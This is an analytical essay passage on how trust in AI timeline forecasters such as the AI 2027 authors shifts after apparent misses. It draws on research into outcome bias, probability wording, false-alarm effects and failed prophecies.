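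These losses are larger than Amodei's because the forecasts were more extreme. A confident "no" is as risky as a confident "yes". Todd writes that in July 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If Marcus meant a 2% chance, he would keep only 9% of a reader's trust compared with someone who had said 20%. That loss should apply mainly to his views on AI and mathematics, and only partly to his doubts about AGI in 2027.

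Greenblatt has also missed in this way. In November 2025 he expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion at the start of May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached that by July 2026. He gave no probability for his forecast, so nobody can work out how much the miss should lower trust in him.

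## How do audiences react when a forecast seems to fail?

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when they know that chance produced it. Forecasters who gave a number seem to lose less credibility after a surprise than those who used words, and a run of false alarms probably makes some people slower to act on the next warning. Nobody has tested these effects on a single forecast made years ahead. The reaction to AI 2027 offers some evidence about such forecasts, since critics declared its scenario postponed in November 2025, about two years before the end of 2027.

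### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people about a decision, the odds behind it and how it turned out, then asked them to rate only the quality of the thinking. In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical cases. In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points.

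The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey ruled this out in another experiment by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated a man's decision to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, their ratings averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected ratings when he took the $200 instead, which averaged 15.1 if the raters learned that he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

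Most people in these experiments thought that results shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the first group about this. Seven said that results were irrelevant, but they had still rated the successful decisions higher. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, and said how willing they would be to let that student choose again. Most did not change their answer after learning the result. Among those who did, 18 became more willing after a win and one became less willing. After a loss, 20 became less willing and five became more willing.

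*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online and found the effect again. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to the 20 students originally tested.

Unlike with a roulette wheel, nobody knows the true odds behind an AI forecast, so a missed date justifies some loss of trust. Any loss beyond that would be outcome bias. The experiments suggest that this bias will occur, but they can't tell us how large it will be, because they used ratings of short stories in which the odds were known.

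A wait of several years could make the bias worse. Baron and Hershey describe earlier work on hindsight bias by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found that people who knew how a story ended overestimated the probability that people who didn't know would give to that ending. In 2028, readers may therefore think it was always obvious whether AGI would arrive in 2027. The roulette results also suggest that officials who ignored AI 2027 will look wise if nothing happens, even if the risk was large enough to prepare for.

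### Whether a number protects the forecaster

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) tested how a surprise affects trust in an expert. Participants read an expert's prediction that an outcome was unlikely, then learned that it had happened. The expert expressed the prediction in words, as a single number, as a range, or in a mixture of words and numbers. Participants' opinions of the expert fell least when the prediction was purely numerical, with no difference between a single number and a range.

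One plausible reason is that "unlikely" sounds like a prediction that the event won't happen. "A 20% chance" reminds people that it might.

The result applies most directly to sceptics about early AGI. If AGI arrives in 2027, someone who called this "unlikely" will probably lose more credibility than someone who gave it a 20% chance, even if both had the same probability in mind. The result applies less well to a forecaster who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the more likely outcome has happened, and only people who took the forecast as a prediction that AGI would arrive should be surprised.

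Participants had also just read the probability, whereas by 2028 few people will remember one from April 2025, though many will remember a title with a year in it. The forecaster can point to the old probability, but doing so may sound like an excuse to anyone hearing it for the first time.

### False alarms about the weather

Weather warnings provide the best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and the experimenters varied how often the computer recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing.

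People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was either very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect on their decisions or on how often they followed the advice. When they were also given the probability of freezing, they made better decisions and followed the advice more often.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found more casualties where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

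Trainor and colleagues (2015) complicate the usual explanation in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. They compared the public's survey answers with each county's false-alarm record. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves after a warning, which agrees with Simmons and Sutter. But a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict how high its residents thought the rate was.

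That doesn't fit well with the idea that people notice false alarms, lose trust and stop responding. Residents may react to experience that they can't report accurately, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behaviour. Simmons and Sutter's results have the same weakness, because the researchers compared existing places and couldn't control the false-alarm rate. LeClerc and Joslyn avoided this problem by setting the false-alarm rate themselves, but their participants risked only points or money in a game.

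None of this applies directly to AI 2027. A tornado warning gives people minutes to act, and they soon learn whether it was right. They also receive many warnings from the same source, so they can learn from its record. AI 2027 is a single forecast that looked 33 months ahead, and its readers have had no comparable series of forecasts to learn from.

Trainor also found that people disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. Some thought a warning was false if no tornado touched down near them, while others were more forgiving. This finding probably does transfer to AI timelines. If AGI arrives in 2029, some people will say that AI 2027 was wrong and others that it was nearly right.

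The public may also trust AI forecasters less because other people's warnings failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in a series that includes nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and observes that civilisation has survived. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Still, people who have lived through several such scares might reasonably demand better evidence for the next one.

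### Whether believers harden after a failure

The idea that a failed prophecy strengthens its followers comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would come in flying saucers to rescue believers. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, she announced that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light.

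According to the book, the members kept their faith and began to seek converts, which they had barely done before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with what they see. Winning new believers would ease that discomfort.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used the researchers' newly unsealed notes to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew this. The group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's closest followers, had written to editors and publishers, and a UFO magazine printed two of his letters. The researchers' notes describe members working hard to convert five teenage visitors. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment, and the 24 volumes of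 Martin's later teachings contain no defense of the prophecy.

The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure he pressed them to admit that the prophecy was wrong, then went outside, came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the world being spared only after this. Even if the members' belief did briefly grow stronger, the book can't show that it would have done so without him.

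Kelly's evidence is stronger on recruitment and interference than on loss of belief. Kelly says Martin recanted, citing her remark to a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Both statements could be attempts to rescue the prophecy rather than admissions that it was false. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and all three went on believing in messages from aliens. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, as quoted by the blog SocraticGadfly (2025), reports that not everyone thinks Kelly's findings overturn the older research.

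Findings about other groups also conflict. The religion scholars Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson each concluded in an influential review that religious groups often survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that scholars find surviving groups more easily than ones that have disappeared, and that some of the supposed survivors didn't survive. Of Melton's five examples, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Kelly also cites studies in which a Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm after the apocalypse it predicted didn't come, and the Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after failed predictions.

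The popular lesson that believers double down therefore rests on weak evidence. It would be a poor guide to AI forecasters anyway, since Martin promised a flood on a specific day, while a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance allows that it may not happen. But her closest followers dropped a specific prediction while keeping the worldview behind it, and people who worry about AI could do the same. That can be reasonable if they have other good reasons to worry, since an error about the date need not affect those reasons.

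### The verdicts of 2025

Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, one of the January 2026 stories about the authors' later forecast dates. Official opinion was less friendly by the end of 2025.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which its chief executive had compared to a PhD-level expert in every topic. Many users found it disappointing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reprints the opening of a December MIT Technology Review report on the aftermath. It quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who felt misled by AI 2027, said the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

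Nothing had yet proved AI 2027 wrong, since 2027 had not begun and one disappointing model is weak evidence about the next two years. Gary Marcus had a better reason for declaring it "officially" postponed that November, because Kokotajlo had just publicly moved his forecast to around 2030. But this showed only that Kokotajlo had changed his mind, and his earlier forecast could still turn out to be more accurate than the new one.

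Marcus also drew a much stronger conclusion than the revision supported. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". A forecaster whose median was five years away, with the same relative spread as the hypothetical forecaster described earlier, would still have given AGI about a 14% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Marcus added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo had stressed his uncertainty, and a forecast of around 2030 implies roughly even odds that AGI arrives this decade. It is also odd to dismiss a forecaster's early date but treat his later one as decisive.

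### How the people who had warned about AI responded

The December report drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous. Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest" and thought AI policy was getting worse.

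A critic could see this as hardening, because they were as committed as ever even though their dates had slipped and the evidence they favoured had turned out weaker than they hoped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the magazine that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI might be 30 years away. She added that expected dates had fallen from many decades to somewhere between a few years and 20, so even after a slight delay they were much earlier than before.

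Both replies are sound if the argument never depended on an early date. They are less convincing as a defence of AI 2027, which has a year in its title and got much of its attention because of that year. Anyone who asked for emergency measures because AGI might arrive within two years should want different measures if AGI is more likely to take ten years.

The interviews can't show whether people in the field become more committed to their views after bad news. Like the studies of surviving religious groups, they covered only people who had stayed. Someone who lost interest in AI safety after GPT-5 would not have been on the magazine's list. The 20 interviewees were also prominent figures, who had more to lose by changing their minds in public. Still, most reported moving their forecast dates later rather than doubling down on them.

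A year after Marcus's verdict, the authors' forecasts had returned to 2027, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones. A government that had dropped its plans for 2027 because the forecasters changed their minds would have had to restart them within about a year.

This shows that a revision is a bad time to declare that a forecast has failed, but it doesn't show that AI 2027 was right. The forecasters could move their dates later again, and 2027 could end without AGI. If it did, Marcus would have been right about the date, although his evidence in 2025 did not justify his certainty. It was reasonable for people to lower their probability for 2027 that autumn, because the forecasters themselves had done so, but Sacks and Krishnan were wrong to treat the question as settled.

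### Crying wolf

The larger worry is that failed warnings will exhaust the public's patience before the danger arrives. If dangerous AI arrives in 2035, officials may remember the warnings about 2027 and ignore people who were wrong only about the year. Marcus has charged that AI 2027 helped speed up the AI race, and *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* extends that charge to people who warned of imminent AGI in general.

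Whether an early warning is worth this risk depends on how much a miss would reduce trust. As an invented example, suppose dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and will otherwise arrive later. A loud warning today raises the chance that a government is ready for an early arrival from 10% to 40%. If dangerous AI doesn't arrive by then, the failed warning lowers the chance that the government will be ready later from 60% to 50%. The warning adds 20% × 30 = 6 percentage points to the overall chance of being ready and takes away 80% × 10 = 8, so it does slightly more harm than good. If the loss of later readiness were only 5 points, the warning would take away 80% × 5 = 4 and be worth giving.

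Nobody knows which of those losses is more realistic for AI. The calculation also leaves out any benefit that carries over. A government that sets up a good team to test AI models in 2026 will probably still have that team in 2035, whether or not it trusts the people who asked for it.

Events in 2026 suggest that the damage from a seemingly failed warning can be temporary. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider their view that fears about AI were overstated. In the autumn, Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes the political scramble that followed as strange, because people had been issuing the same warnings for years. The essay is sceptical of those warnings and criticises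 the press for accepting them too easily.

These cases suggest that the public has not stopped listening, probably because people can see AI improving. Villagers in the fable had only the boy's word that there was a wolf, whereas anyone can try a new AI model. If progress had stalled after GPT-5, the reputation of AI 2027 might not have recovered so quickly.

Warnings can get attention from newspapers and officials without being believed. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the blogger alex wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres and people who fear extinction have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. An audience for a critic of the technology industry is not typical, but Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, concludes that few people outside a small community take such warnings very seriously.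 One reason the essay gives, unrelated to failed dates, is that the warnings are badly delivered. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, in a tone that Wennerberg compares to sharing a fun fact. Others obscure the danger with dry qualifications.

Qualifications protect forecasters after a miss but make their warnings easier to ignore beforehand. One of Wennerberg's examples is the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave "maybe 20%" odds that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. By that estimate, there is about an 80% chance that nothing of the kind happens by November 2027. If nothing does, many people will call the warning a false alarm.

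### A proposal to reassess in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from June 2025, proposes that if the situation in 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people who worry about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The author accepts that the danger could be real, but suspects that some of the fear comes from emotional distress that people would find a reason to hold on to whatever happened. The post compares this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. The author predicts that by 2028 people will be saying that timelines were a little too short but AGI is just around the corner.

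Setting the date early is a good idea because it makes it harder to make excuses later. The post also anticipates the excuse that AI 2027 failed because so many people read it and acted on it.

The first person to reply objected that the test would come too soon. They thought most people with fairly short timelines saw 2032–2037 as the most likely period, and guessed that a change of strategy in 2028 wouldn't make sense according to roughly 80% of registered predictions, since most forecasters did not expect anything terrible to have happened by then. They also said, apparently from memory, that the AI 2027 team itself gave 2029 a higher probability than 2027. But when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027.

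The objection is right about most forecasts. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should lose only a little trust if it doesn't. Its absence would also be weak evidence about how dangerous AGI will be when it comes. But the objection now applies less to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts for 2027 are much bolder than they were in mid-2025. January 2028 will be a fair time to reassess those forecasts, and Shlegeris's 20% can be checked a little earlier. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so it will hardly have been tested by then.

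The proposal's own condition is harder to apply. AI in late 2026 already looks very different from AI in mid-2025, so on one reading the situation can no longer be "basically" the same. Elsewhere, the post proposes that people reconsider if they see more signs of growing danger than actual catastrophe. That would be true in almost any year before a catastrophe, even the year just before it, so it can't distinguish a justified alarm from a false one. A better test would name things that should be visible by January 2028 if the fear is justified, but not otherwise. The post asks readers to suggest some but offers none.
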